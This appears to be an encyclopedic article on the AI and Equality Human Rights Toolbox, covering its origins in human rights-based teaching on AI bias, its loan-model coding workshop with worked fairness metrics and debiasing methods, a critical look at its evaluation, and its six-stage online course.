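# The AI and Equality Human Rights Toolbox

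## Origins in Geneva and the first EPFL workshops, 2017 to 2020

The AI and Equality Human Rights Toolbox is a teaching initiative for people who build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence (AI). It shows them how to consider human rights at every stage of making an AI system, from choosing its purpose to monitoring it in use. Women at the Table, a gender equality organisation in Geneva, runs it. The Toolbox now includes workshops, a coding notebook, a free online course hosted by the Sorbonne Center for Artificial Intelligence (SCAI) in Paris, an online community and regional editions. *AI & EQUALITY*, the project's entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, lists intended users from policy makers and aid organisations to "everyone". The Toolbox began with a much smaller audience of students in Lausanne, who signed up for a few hours of teaching on gender bias.

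Caitlin Kraft-Buchman founded Women at the Table in 2015. At the time, technology organisations were not dealing with gender bias and women's rights groups were not engaging with new technology, according to *W@TT*, an anniversary tribute from the A+ Alliance, a coalition that Women at the Table co-founded. Kraft-Buchman came to the subject through trade rules and technical standards. She explained on a podcast that she had come to see both as hidden operating systems of the world, and that algorithms looked like another (Byford and Kraft-Buchman, 2024, *Diversity in the AI life-cycle with Caitlin Kraft-Buchman*).

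From early on she had two partners: the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), also in Geneva, and EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, which supplied the students and the rooms. An event notice from the Sorbonne Center for AI traces the Toolbox to a conversation in 2017 with Veronica Birga, then head of OHCHR's women's rights division, and Asako Hattori, a human rights officer who later taught in the workshops. *<AI & Equality> A Human Rights Toolbox* (Kypraiou, Kraft-Buchman and Gatica-Perez, 2021) describes the project as OHCHR's first venture among university computer science students, and its only one at that date.

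### The lunch of 2017

Women at the Table and the OHCHR division invited professors from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the University of Geneva to a lunch on gender and AI. Kraft-Buchman recalls that the question was whether the two had anything to do with each other. Nisheeth Vishnoi and Elisa Celis, then professors at EPFL and now at Yale, gave a talk on how bias in data sets affects machine learning. Another professor then stood up and said he was glad to be a mathematician, since "numbers are pure". After a small silence, a colleague asked him "who picks the 3, and who picks the y?", according to the A+ Alliance's *Bringing the AI & Equality*.

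The story comes from Kraft-Buchman and her organisations, and its details vary slightly between versions (on the podcast the letter is an x). Like many founding anecdotes, it has probably improved with retelling. The colleague's point still holds, because somebody has to decide what to count, whom to count and what the formula should predict.

### How inequality gets into a model

A machine learning model is a mathematical rule for making predictions that a program derives from data, rather than one a person writes by hand. Suppose a bank wants to predict who will repay a loan. Its engineers collect records of past loans, including each borrower's income, job and credit history, and whether the borrower repaid. A program starts with a rough rule, compares its predictions with the recorded outcomes, adjusts the rule to reduce the errors, and repeats this many times. The bank then applies the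 finished rule to new applicants. Because the model is based entirely on past decisions and their results, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues conclude in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) that it reproduces unfair patterns in the data, along with the other patterns, to the extent that they help it predict.

They divide what people loosely call "biased data" into two kinds, and the Toolbox teaches the same two terms. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it currently is. It can come from sampling. A bank knows whether its own borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it turned away would have, so a model trained on borrowers alone may misjudge everyone else. Statistical bias can also come from measurement. Immigrant communities have historically done more of their borrowing outside banks. If the records count only bank loans, people who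 faithfully repaid a cousin or a neighbour look less reliable than they are.

Societal bias remains even when the data are representative and accurate. Mitchell and colleagues imagine a perfect measurement of crime. The data would be free of statistical bias but would still reflect an unequal society, including its choices about what to define as a crime. Better data cannot correct this, and there may be no technical solution.

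A much-discussed case from health care shows how the two are connected. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that selected patients for extra care, using the cost of their care as a proxy for how ill they were. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, the health system had historically spent less on Black patients than on others with a comparable burden of illness, so the algorithm gave them lower need scores. Cost was an accurate record of spending but a poor measure of need, because access to care was unequal. The finding concerned one algorithm at one academic medical centre, a limit repeated in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Obermeyer's team later built a corrected version that was fairer and more accurate.

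People with technical training seem to find societal bias harder to see than statistical bias. Kraft-Buchman told Byford that her team once asked a group of doctoral researchers to apply the Toolbox's questions to their own work. All reported statistical bias and none reported societal bias. This anecdote covers only one group, but it explains why the founders thought a course in better statistics would not be enough.

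### The principles and where they come from

They turned to human rights, the entitlements every person has by being human. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights listed them in 1948, and later treaties made many of them binding. Lawyers call a person who has a right a rights-holder, and the state or other body accountable for respecting that right a duty-bearer.

AI & Equality's *Our Methodology* sets out the three groups of principles that the Toolbox teaches. Equality and non-discrimination means that all people have the same rights, whatever their sex, race, language or other status. A lender, for instance, would have to check whether its model rejects creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men. Participation and inclusion means that people are entitled to take a real part in developments that affect them. Kraft-Buchman gives the example of an American emergency-room system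 that ranked patients by how often they had seen a doctor in the past year. People without insurance, who rarely see one, went to the back of the queue. She argues that an intake nurse or a patient at the design meeting would have caught the mistake. Accountability and rule of law means that duty-bearers answer for what they do, and that people they wrong can seek redress.

The Toolbox takes its wording almost unchanged from a UN document on foreign aid. After a 1997 reform programme, UN agencies began to organise their aid around human rights, each with its own idea of what that involved. In May 2003 they met to agree on a shared version, which became *The Human Rights Based Approach to Development Cooperation* (2003). It has three parts. Every programme should aim to further human rights. Human rights standards and principles should guide the work from the first assessment to the final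 evaluation. The work should also strengthen the ability of rights-holders to claim their rights and of duty-bearers to meet their obligations. The Toolbox keeps all three parts, adds an explicit duty to comply with human rights law, and turns the approach into questions for developers to ask at each stage of production.

Read strictly, the UN text requires activities to aim directly at contributing to rights, so those that advance rights "only incidentally" do not necessarily qualify. A profitable loan model that happened to treat men and women alike could well fail to qualify.

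### Rights or ethics

By 2020, many companies and public bodies had published AI ethics principles, and researchers were developing mathematical definitions of fairness. The project's early website, AI & Equality's *A Human Rights Toolbox*, gives the founders' case for starting from human rights instead. Fairness, they argue, belongs to ethics and political philosophy, where several conceptions of justice compete. Human rights are "often better defined and measurable", and most are set out in national or international law, which turns a company's voluntary promise into an obligation. Rights also apply across borders, so a developer in Lausanne and a borrower in Lagos can appeal to the same text.

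Kraft-Buchman told Byford that she had counted more than 80 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, similar but not identical, which lets an organisation choose the ones that suit it. Human rights, by contrast, are "agreed upon law", she said, and don't have to be rewritten for each new technology because they rest on principles.

Measurability is the main weakness of the human rights-based approach, and the founders knew it. In their slides of September 2021, *<AI & EQUALITY> A Human Rights Toolbox*, Kypraiou, Kraft-Buchman and Gatica-Perez described the approach as a "conceptual framework without a universal definition". Different actors used slightly different versions, people understood it mainly in legal terms, and nobody had translated it into general guidance for data scientists. Versions differ even within the founders' own circle. Under the UN text of 2003, a programme should actively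 further rights, whereas the A+ Alliance's *What is a human rights-based approach to AI?* treats rights as a baseline that a system must meet, which is a different and probably easier test.

The admission is about the approach, while the founders' argument is about the rights themselves, which can have a firm legal text even if the method for honouring them in software is vague. But a data scientist needs the method. A treaty that forbids discrimination by sex does not specify how large a gap between men's and women's refusal rates is too large, and in 2020 human rights gave her about as little guidance on that question as ethics did. Kypraiou and her co-authors said their project would supply the missing guidance.

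Others have since worked on the same gap. In *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) have evaluators choose the tasks in which a model could harm a right, design metrics for the likelihood, severity and reach of the harm, and interpret the results for each right. They tested the method on five language models writing political news. Their metrics leave out whether anyone can repair the harm, because that depends on the organisation using the model and cannot be measured by testing the model's output.

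The claim about legal force is also somewhat too strong. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), which Kraft-Buchman co-wrote, acknowledges that formal obligations under international human rights law fall primarily on states. States must ensure that private actors within their control respect rights. The UN's principles for business also ask companies to respect them, but these principles are non-binding soft law. The paper calls the consolidation of the human rights regime "incomplete and contested", which is much more guarded than Kraft-Buchman's remark to Byford that every country agrees on it. For a bank, the enforceable rule will usually be a national discrimination law. Human rights law still gives the founders a firmer basis than a voluntary code would, because a state that has ratified a treaty cannot choose which of its duties to follow.

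AI researchers later gave support to the founders' position, though they started from a different concern. In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022), Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues observed that most research on fair AI takes place in Western institutions and carries Western values, usually unstated, into products used worldwide. They argued that any attempt at ethical AI builds in somebody's values, so researchers should name those values and choose ones with wide support. They considered human rights the most promising candidate. Rights also help to establish who has duties to whom, and they give engineers, campaigners and the people a system affects a shared language. Of 138 papers and abstracts from the 2019 and 2020 meetings of a leading conference on fairness in AI, the researchers found only one research paper and two tutorials that engaged with human rights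 scholarship. On that evidence, Kraft-Buchman was right that people in the field were hearing very little about rights when her workshops began.

One objection is that human rights are also Western values, and that spreading them through software is a kind of neo-imperialism. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that Western states and NGOs have at times used rights claims strategically, and that the idea of human rights is still associated with this. They reply that the drafting committee of the Universal Declaration included members from China, Chile, Lebanon, India and the Soviet Union, that people from the Global South helped build the institutions that enforce rights, and that anti-colonial movements used the language of rights against outside powers. They borrow the term "relative universality" from the political scientist Jack Donnelly. In this view, rights are a minimal response to threats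 that modern institutions pose everywhere, and communities can build on that minimum in their own ways.

This answer works well for where rights come from and who supports them, but it does less to address disagreement over what a given right requires. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) acknowledges that certain interpretations can vary between cultures. The developer in Lausanne and the borrower in Lagos may interpret the same text differently.

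### The workshop of 13 February 2020

The organisers date their first EPFL workshops to 2019, the year given in Kraft-Buchman's *The AI & Equality Human Rights Toolbox*. The Sorbonne notice names Daniel Gatica-Perez, an EPFL professor, as a host in both 2019 and 2020. *AI & Gender*, an entry in EPFL's events calendar for 13 February 2020, gives that year's programme.

EPFL's Digital Humanities Institute and Equal Opportunities Office hosted the session, which was open to all EPFL undergraduate and graduate students. Kraft-Buchman and Hattori spoke. The announcement began with the "standardized male", the person assumed to be typical in twentieth-century drug trials, city transit systems and trade rules, and warned that algorithms were inheriting the same assumption. In three hours of exercises and discussion, students were to learn to explain a human rights-based approach to AI, work out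 how gender bias arises in research and design, and choose tools to reduce it. The session used gender as a "prism" for looking at human rights more broadly.

Students also received a gender checklist for computer science and engineering, which the organisers had written for students, faculty and staff to use daily. Four to six weeks later, students could attend a voluntary 90-minute session to try the checklist on real research and design problems and discuss what had come up in their own work. This follow-up was the most promising part of the plan, because enthusiasm at a workshop is weak evidence that students will use a checklist weeks later. The session would have fallen between 12 and 26 March, four to six weeks after 13 February 2020, and Switzerland suspended classroom teaching because of COVID-19 in the middle of that period. It is unclear whether the session took place.

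The 2020 programme listed no coding. Students could leave with a checklist and a vocabulary, but they had not yet tried either on a working model.

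## The coding workshop and its spread through universities, 2021 to 2023

Sofia Kypraiou, a master's student in data science at EPFL, added the code. She began the project in December 2020 as her thesis, which Gatica-Perez supervised. In 2021, Women at the Table made her one of its first technology fellows. On her project page, *<AI & Equality>*, she calls the result a "prototype".

Universities already offered more than 300 courses on the ethics of technology, according to slides Kypraiou and colleagues presented in September 2021. But the courses were separate from the rest of computer science, so students saw ethics as someone else's specialism. Kypraiou responded by putting human rights into a Jupyter notebook, a type of document data scientists regularly use that mixes text with code the reader can run and change. The group Virtual Activism later posted a link to a copy on Google Colab,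 which runs notebooks in a web browser.

The new workshop lasted three hours. A human rights specialist introduced the principles, a researcher gave a talk on related work, and the students then worked on the notebook. Jessica Pidoux was the researcher at EPFL on 26 March 2021 and spoke about re-engineering the algorithm of the dating app Tinder, according to AI & Equality's *Upcoming Events*. SCAI's *Workshop on human rights and AI* allotted about half an hour, including discussion, to each of the first two parts of a later session in Paris, leaving nearly two hours for the code. The workshop was intended for senior undergraduates, graduates and doctoral researchers with some experience of data science, according to AI & Equality's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

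### From a principle to a plot

In the notebook's exercise, students use a data set of loan applicants to predict who will repay. They learn some fairness metrics, explore the data and build a baseline model without trying to reduce bias, so that they can compare later versions against it. Then they try to reduce bias in the data (pre-processing), in the model's training (in-processing) and in its predictions (post-processing).

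Before writing any code, students ask questions about the data. Many of these questions come from *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that every data set, like every electronic component, come with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended uses. Students ask who created the loan data and why, and who is missing from it.

Kypraiou and colleagues give one example that goes all the way from a human right to code. They start with the principle of participation and inclusion and pair it with a question from Gebru's list: "Does the dataset identify any subpopulations (e.g., by age, gender)?" Students answer by plotting the applicants by demographic group. If the plot shows few women, they know to check whether the model works badly for women.

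This gives programmers a procedure to follow, which most statements of principle do not. But the procedure is narrower than the principle, because a bar chart can show that women are in the data without giving women any say in whether the bank should use the model.

Gebru and colleagues wanted the creators of a data set to read the questions before collecting anything, while they could still change their plans, and did not intend the questions as a checklist. Workshop students instead begin a "critical analysis checklist" for data that somebody else has already collected. They can still decide whether the data suit the task, which was the other use Gebru and colleagues hoped for.

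### Measuring fairness

*AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) cites a count of at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness. Some compare similar individuals, and others compare groups. Readers need only two group metrics to follow the loan case.

Take 100 invented borrowers, 60 men and 40 women, and an invented baseline model that decides whom the bank would approve.

| Borrowers | Number | Approved by the model |
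|---|---|---|
| Men who repaid | 36 | 27 |
| Men who did not repay | 24 | 6 |
| Women who repaid | 16 | 8 |
| Women who did not repay | 24 | 6 |

Demographic parity requires the model to approve the same share of each group:

P(approved | man) = P(approved | woman)

The vertical bar means "given that the person is". Here the model approves 33 of 60 men (55%) and 14 of 40 women (35%), so it fails by 20 percentage points.

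Equalised odds takes account of who actually repaid. It requires two equalities, one for people who repaid and one for people who did not:

P(approved | man, repaid) = P(approved | woman, repaid)

P(approved | man, did not repay) = P(approved | woman, did not repay)

The model passes the second test because it approves 25% of the non-payers in both groups. It fails the first because it approves 75% of the men who repaid but only 50% of the women who did. The later online course emphasizes that the two metrics can conflict.

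The baseline model is right about 71 of the 100 borrowers, but that figure alone does not show the difference between men and women. The slides therefore stress the importance of evaluating a model separately for each subgroup. A practical drawback of equalised odds is that a bank can check it only for people it has already lent to.

### Reweighing the data

Deleting the gender column from a dataset often fails to stop a model from discriminating by gender, because other columns that correlate with gender carry much of the same information. Kamiran and Calders (2011) reported this problem in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* and called it the redlining effect.

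The notebook uses another of their techniques, reweighing. It leaves every record as it is but changes how much each one counts in training. The weight for each combination of group and outcome is:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The label is the recorded outcome, here whether the person repaid. The top of the fraction is how common the combination would be if gender and repayment were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is. Of the 100 borrowers, 60% are men and 52% repaid, so if the two were unrelated, 0.60 × 0.52 = 31.2% would be men who repaid. The actual share is 36%, so each of these men gets a weight of 0.312 / 0.36, or about 0.87.

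| Borrowers | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who repaid | 36 | 0.87 | 31.2 |
| Men who did not repay | 24 | 1.2 | 28.8 |
| Women who repaid | 16 | 1.3 | 20.8 |
| Women who did not repay | 24 | 0.8 | 19.2 |

Before reweighing, 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid. Afterwards, the weighted repayment rate is 52% for both men (31.2 out of 60) and women (20.8 out of 40). A program trained on the reweighted data is penalized more for misjudging a woman who repaid than for misjudging a man who did.

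Kamiran and Calders also describe a blunter method, "massaging", which changes the labels. By their formula, the bank would have to relabel five women as having repaid and five men as having defaulted. Reweighing avoids falsifying labels, but it does not guarantee equal approval rates, because income, job and other columns may still differ between men and women. Kamiran and Calders say only that a model trained on balanced data is likely to discriminate less.

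Reweighing also assumes that the gap should not exist. That assumption is easy to accept in one of their own scenarios, where employers had systematically favoured white men for senior posts and the labels reflected that prejudice. It is harder to accept for loan repayment. If women repaid less often because they earned less, the records are accurate and the bias is societal. The weighted data then describe a more equal society than the one the bank lends in. A bank may have good reasons to train its model on such data, but it cannot derive them from the formula.

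### Constraining the model and correcting its predictions

For the in-processing step, students build a model with what the slides call a "meta classifier". The slides do not credit its inventors, but it is very probably the algorithm in *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018), by Celis, Huang and colleagues, who were all at EPFL. Two of them, Elisa Celis and Nisheeth Vishnoi, had given the talk at the 2017 lunch. IBM's widely used software library AI Fairness 360 contains all three methods in the loan case. The Linux Foundation page for the library lists a "meta-fair classifier" among its algorithms, and OECD's *AI Fairness 360* credits the library's meta-algorithm to Celis and her co-authors.

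Ordinary training looks for the rule that makes the fewest wrong predictions. Celis and colleagues add a condition:

lowest group's rate / highest group's rate ≥ τ

The algorithm is called "meta" because the rate can be the approval rate, the approval rate among people who repaid, or one of many others. The threshold τ (tau) lies between 0 and 1, where 1 means perfect equality. The invented baseline model has approval rates of 35% and 55%, a ratio of 0.64, so it would fail a threshold of 0.8.

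Finding the best rule under such a condition is mathematically difficult, so Celis and colleagues break the problem into easier ones, in each of which every group's rate must fall within a fixed range. For example, a rule that approves between 40% and 50% of men and between 40% and 50% of women always has a ratio of at least 0.8. They proved that their method comes close to the best possible rule, and it often lost little accuracy in tests on census, credit and criminal justice data. Somebody still has to choose the rate and the threshold, which human rights law leaves open.

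The last step, post-processing, changes the model's predictions to satisfy equalised odds without changing the model itself. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced the method. As Bellamy and colleagues describe it, a program calculates the probabilities with which to switch predictions in each group.

On the invented data, the solution with the fewest errors leaves the women's results unchanged and makes the men's worse. Each man the model approved keeps his approval with probability 5/8, and each man it refused gains approval with probability 1/8. On average, the bank now approves 18 of the 36 men who repaid and 6 of the 24 who did not. These rates, 50% and 25%, match the women's, so the predictions satisfy equalised odds. But no additional women get loans, nine fewer creditworthy men get them, and the number of wrong predictions rises from 29 to 38.

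Real models often do better because they produce a score for each person instead of a yes or no. A bank can then move the cut-off for each group and change the most doubtful decisions first, which Kamiran and Calders found loses much less accuracy. Either way, the bank is using a person's gender to decide on their loan, which is hard to reconcile with a course that starts from non-discrimination. Kamiran and Calders cite the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids creditors to discriminate by sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, and they designed reweighing so that the finished model does not need gender as an input.

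Bellamy and colleagues tried nine of these methods on three standard data sets. In the census results they present in detail, reweighing made predictions noticeably fairer with little loss of accuracy, while the equalised-odds corrections changed hardly anything. The results for credit data were much less certain, probably because that data set has only 1,000 records. A method could therefore succeed or fail by chance in a class that uses a small data set.

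On its web page, AI & Equality tells students that fairness is an ethical concept that depends on context, and that "there can never be a tool or software" that fully removes bias from data or makes a model fair. The slides also list assumptions behind the usual fairness metrics. One is that each decision can be judged separately, although refusing loans to a whole neighbourhood may do more harm than the same number of scattered refusals. Another is that everyone can be counted equally, although a refusal hurts a poor applicant more than a rich one. The same web page nonetheless describes the exercise as "debiasing data and algorithms", which may lead some students to overlook the warning.

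### The evaluation of 2021

Kypraiou and colleagues evaluated the workshop over three sessions at EPFL and University College Dublin, using a questionnaire, semi-structured interviews and feedback from colleagues. They reported a "marked increase" in students' awareness of human rights principles, and said that students had become better at recognising bias and choosing tools to reduce it.

The Dublin session, held on 20 May 2021, lasted two hours instead of three and left out the research talk. Its 12 final participants came from the social sciences, whereas those at EPFL were data scientists. The project's list of events shows only three workshops before September 2021, the first in February 2020. If those are the three in the evaluation, only two can have tested the notebook, because Kypraiou had not started her thesis when the first took place.

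The slides list overall satisfaction as "4.7/5 = 98%", but 4.7 out of 5 is 94%. That is still a very good score, though in a class of 12, one student giving a 3 instead of a 5 lowers the average by 0.17.

The larger problem is that satisfaction does not show how much students learned. Kypraiou and colleagues listed the difficulty of assessing how far students had learned the critical concepts as a limitation. They also found the material "rich yet quite heavy" and the workshops demanding to staff and organise.

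People who have just spent an afternoon on human rights will probably say they are more aware of human rights, and some may have come because they already cared about the subject. Without a comparison group, the evaluation cannot separate the effect of the notebook from that of the opening talk, or from that of any other class on bias. It also cannot show whether anyone later built a system differently. A stronger test would have given students a biased data set to examine before and after the workshop, and set the same task for similar students who had not attended, though this would have been a lot to ask of a master's thesis. The 2021 slides list "validation of the methodology" under future work.

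### From Lausanne to Bangkok

Under the plan for growth, each new university would supply a professor or doctoral researcher to present local work, while the human rights module and the notebook stayed the same. In October 2021, Kraft-Buchman, Kypraiou and Asako Hattori of OHCHR taught the material as guests in a master's course on critical data studies shared by the University of Lausanne and EPFL, according to A+ Alliance's *<AI & Equality>: Guest lecturer at Critical Data Studies course*.

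Workshops became more frequent in the spring of 2022. The team taught Gates scholars at Cambridge in March, with a talk by Kayla Brown on how technology companies manage human rights. Eindhoven University of Technology came closest to the original plan, hosting three sessions on trustworthy, explainable and accountable AI, each with a different researcher. The Sorbonne Center for AI held its first workshop in May. In June, Kypraiou and colleagues offered a one-hour version for up to 20 people at an arts festival in Linz, Austria, which was probably too short to cover the full loan case.

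In 2023 the project expanded well beyond Europe, partly through virtual workshops. The A+ Alliance lists 14 hosts for that year, including Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana, Makerere University in Uganda, the University of Lagos, the American University in Cairo, Chile's national AI centre and Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok. At Makerere the host was a research hub for AI in maternal, sexual and reproductive health. The Human Rights Division of the Swiss foreign ministry, the Oak Foundation and Canada's International Development Research Centre paid for the expansion. The A+ Alliance published no attendance figures or results with its list.

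The Toolbox's entry in the OECD catalogue states, under the heading "VALIDATION", that leading academic institutions have validated the method. As support, it cites Kypraiou's thesis and this list of workshop hosts, which includes EPFL, the Sorbonne and Eindhoven three times each. SCAI's notice of April 2023 likewise credits the thesis with "a validated methodology", although validation was still future work when Kypraiou presented it in 2021.

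Hosts thought the workshop worth an afternoon, some invited the team back, and the material was portable enough to teach in Ghana and Thailand. But none of the hosts was testing the method, so its spread to twenty universities doesn't show that it changes how students build models. Validating it would require measuring what participants do differently afterwards.

The OECD listing adds no weight to the claim either, because a disclaimer on the entry states that the OECD has not vetted or endorsed the tools. The catalogue also invites users to describe how they used a tool, but the Toolbox's entry has no use cases.

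## The free online course and its six-stage method, 2024 to 2025

The workshop worked best for people who could already program, which left out most of the people who decide how AI is used. According to the A+ Alliance, by 2022 the team had begun "to see the need for policy makers" and other interested people to use the material too. After a busy year of teaching in 2023, Women at the Table signed a memorandum of understanding with SCAI and turned the workshop into an online course.

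Emma Kallina, a doctoral candidate in responsible AI at Cambridge, and Anna-Maria Georguieva, a data science student at Berkeley, joined Kypraiou, Kraft-Buchman and Pilar Grant, the strategic designer at Women at the Table, to make a team of five. Kallina's doctoral work was on stakeholder engagement, or how developers involve the people with an interest in a system, which comes up at nearly every stage of the method.

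The Sorbonne Center for AI (SCAI) first scheduled the course to run in person in Paris from 19 to 26 January 2024, according to its *Human Rights Toolbox* (2024). The online version opened in February. SCAI publicised it on 6 March in *New online course* (2024), promising examples from financial services, recruitment, health devices and large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

### Five modules in eight hours

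Module 1 introduces human rights law and the ways AI can conflict with it. Module 2 goes through the six stages of the AI lifecycle and shows where harm can enter each one. Module 3 covers fairness metrics. Module 4 returns to the six stages and adds questions for developers, tools and examples of good practice. Module 5 applies the method to two case studies, which students with some programming experience can follow in a Jupyter notebook.

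The team reworded most of the module titles after the Paris course, and two of the changes altered the meaning. Module 2, "How Discrimination Enters the AI Lifecycle", became "How Harms to Human Rights Enter the AI Lifecycle" in A+ Alliance's *The AI & Equality Human Rights 5 Modules Course* (2024). The new title is broader, since a system can treat everyone alike and still invade everyone's privacy. Module 3's title changed from a neutral description of fairness concepts to a claim, "Technical Measures are Not Neutral".

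The free course takes about eight hours, and anyone who passes a multiple-choice exam gets a certificate from SCAI. This kind of exam is much better suited to testing whether students know what equalised odds means than to testing whether they can choose a metric for a particular system, a choice that depends on the setting, according to module 3.

Students can take the course alone on SCAI's site. An earlier version of the catalogue entry, OECD's *AI & EQUALITY Community & Online Course*, also listed monthly discussion groups, one for each module, and a free one-hour introduction for organisations that were still deciding. In 2025 the team added a tutored version, which it planned to run twice. A+ Alliance's *AI & Equality June Summer School!* (2025) lists four Tuesday afternoon sessions in June and July for the second run, along with one to two hours of reading a week, a weekly informal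 meeting for questions, and office hours for help with the code. The tutored version takes roughly twice the study time of the solo course and lets students discuss the material with other people.

The course was still open in May 2026, when SCAI Education, the centre's teaching platform, listed it among its available courses. Neither SCAI nor Women at the Table appears to have published how many people have enrolled or finished. The size of the project's online community doesn't show how many people took the course, because people can join without taking it.

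### The six stages

Kraft-Buchman told Byford that nearly everyone agrees on the stages of the AI lifecycle, although some people count five and some eight. The Toolbox uses six. The OECD entry cites a 2025 white paper, *Integrating Human Rights Considerations Along the AI Lifecycle*, for a fuller account of the initiative. The African edition of the Toolbox, a later adaptation, had a webinar for each stage, from A+ Alliance's *The African AI & Equality Toolbox Webinar 1* (2025) in September to *The African AI & Equality Toolbox Webinar 6* (2025) in November. Most of the harms below come from that series, and are illustrated with a hypothetical lender that wants to use AI to offer small loans by phone to farmers in rural Ghana.

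The first stage is to set the objective and assemble the team. Kraft-Buchman calls the objective a "North Star" because developers should check every later decision against it. The A+ Alliance warns that AI systems for African farming, schooling and public health often arrive ready-made, built around problems that outsiders assumed people had. The imaginary lender has assumed that farmers need credit. If farmers say they instead need drought insurance or a buyer who pays on time, even the best loan model would be a waste of money.

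The remedy is to let the people affected help define the problem. Kraft-Buchman counts their lived experience as a form of expertise, alongside technical skill and knowledge of society. She does not think hiring a few women would be enough. "All women are not gender experts", she told Byford, and she dislikes the assumption that women will naturally look after everyone else. The team should also begin a human rights impact assessment at this point, before it builds anything.

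At the second stage, the team turns the objective into requirements for what the system must do, for whom, and under what conditions. According to the A+ Alliance, foreign partners or funders often write these without knowing much about daily use, so they specify fast internet or an English-only interface. A farmer with a basic phone and a weak signal then can't apply, even if the model is fair. The suggested response is to identify constraints early, including literacy, consent and who holds power over whom, and to make any trade-off between speed, scale and equity deliberately.

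Kraft-Buchman's story of the American emergency room is another example. The objective, to treat the sickest people first, was sound, but someone mistakenly turned it into a requirement to rank patients by their past visits to a doctor.

That story is best treated as an illustration. Kraft-Buchman attributes it to the *New England Journal of Medicine* but does not name a study. It closely resembles a study by Obermeyer and colleagues in *Science*, and she may have been recalling a version of that. The algorithm in that study used costs rather than visits and did not involve waiting rooms, but the study provides data to support the same lesson about proxies.

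In the third stage, data discovery, the team finds data and decides whether they suit the task. The A+ Alliance observes that many African projects use data about people elsewhere, or local data that lack African languages or information about women. Its webinar covered the Toolbox's "Essential Questions" for this stage using a case on preventing gender-based violence online. A filter trained only on abuse written in English will probably miss a threat written in Hausa. The lender in Ghana could have a less visible problem. If a husband owns the family's phone, his wife's repayments may appear in the records under his name. Counting the men and women in the data would not reveal this, so somebody would have to ask the farmers how they use their phones.

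Next the team selects and trains a model. Imported models often do worse in places that their training data do not reflect, and the A+ Alliance adds that a model needs more than accuracy to be trustworthy. A rural health worker or a student should be able to understand what the system is doing and why. This standard is hard to meet because even engineers struggle to explain individual decisions by the most complex models. A lender that followed it might have to choose a simple points system based on a handful of facts, and perhaps accept some more mistakes. At this stage, Kraft-Buchman advises experimenting with several fairness metrics and checking each against the objective, instead of "trying to shoehorn everything" into one.

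The fifth stage is testing. The A+ Alliance says developers in Africa often face pressure to launch quickly and skip proper tests in the place where people will use the system. It wants testing "with communities, not just on them", and it wants developers to ask who decides whether a system works, who may challenge it and who has the power to stop it. If the lender only measured its model's accuracy on old loans, it would not learn whether a farmer understands why she was refused or whom she could call about it. The question about stopping the system is the hardest for a company to answer honestly. Farmers can object during a trial, but the launch will go ahead unless the lender has agreed in advance to act on their objections.

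Deployment, the last stage, covers everything that happens while the system is in use. Money for oversight tends to run short after launch. The A+ Alliance writes that a system introduced by foreign organisations can drop out of view "even as its consequences grow". It proposes planning for continuous monitoring, sharing control with the people affected, and keeping open "the possibility of 'no'". Suppose the lender trained its model on records from years of good rain. In the first drought, reliable farmers would miss payments, and a model that kept learning from new records could rate them as bad risks for years afterwards. The lender could catch this early if it had budgeted for someone to monitor the results.

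Numbered stages can make it seem that a team completes each one and forgets it. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) presents HEAT, a toolkit for developers working under the EU's AI law, as an alternative to checklists that different teams complete in a fixed order. HEAT has seven "spaces", such as data governance and stakeholder engagement, which team members revisit throughout a project. Kraft-Buchman agrees that development is not linear. For example, a team choosing a model may discover that it has to collect its data again. If developers follow her advice, the two approaches probably differ little in practice. But a numbered stage is easier to declare finished under a deadline, and SCAI promised students "checklists" in its description of the Paris course.

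### Why fairness metrics conflict

Module 3 teaches that different metrics can lead to contradictory results in the real world. To illustrate with an invented example, two groups of 100 people apply for loans. In group A, 60 would repay, and in group B, 40 would. The bank has a model that predicts exactly who will repay.

| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Refused, but would have repaid | Approved, but would not repay |
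|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone who would repay | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve 50 in each group | 50 | 50 | 10, all in A | 10, all in B |

The first rule satisfies equalised odds, because in both groups the bank approves everyone who would repay and no one who would not. It fails demographic parity, because the groups' approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. The second rule satisfies demographic parity but fails equalised odds. Among people who would repay, the bank approves 83% in group A (50 of 60) and 100% in group B. Among those who would not, it approves none in group A and 17% in group B (10 of 60).

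A better model can't remove the conflict, since this one is already perfect. Nor would a cleverer compromise. Let r be the share of a group who would repay, t the share of those people whom the bank approves, and f the share it approves among the rest. Then:

approval rate = t × r + f × (1 − r)

Equalised odds requires t and f to be the same in both groups. Subtracting group B's approval rate from group A's gives:

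gap = (t − f) × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.2 × (t − f)

Demographic parity requires the gap to be zero, so t must equal f. The bank would then approve people who would repay and people who would not at the same rate, as if it tossed a coin for each applicant. When two groups repay at different rates, any model that helps predict repayment must therefore fail at least one of the two metrics.

Somebody must therefore choose between the two rules, and the A+ Alliance says the choice should be conscious and take account of the system's social and technical setting. There are decent arguments against each rule. Under the first, group B gets a third fewer loans than group A. If its members repay less often because banks and employers have shut them out, accurate lending will help to keep them poor. Under the second, ten people in group A lose loans they would have repaid, and ten in group B take on debts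 they will not repay, which may harm them more than a refusal would.

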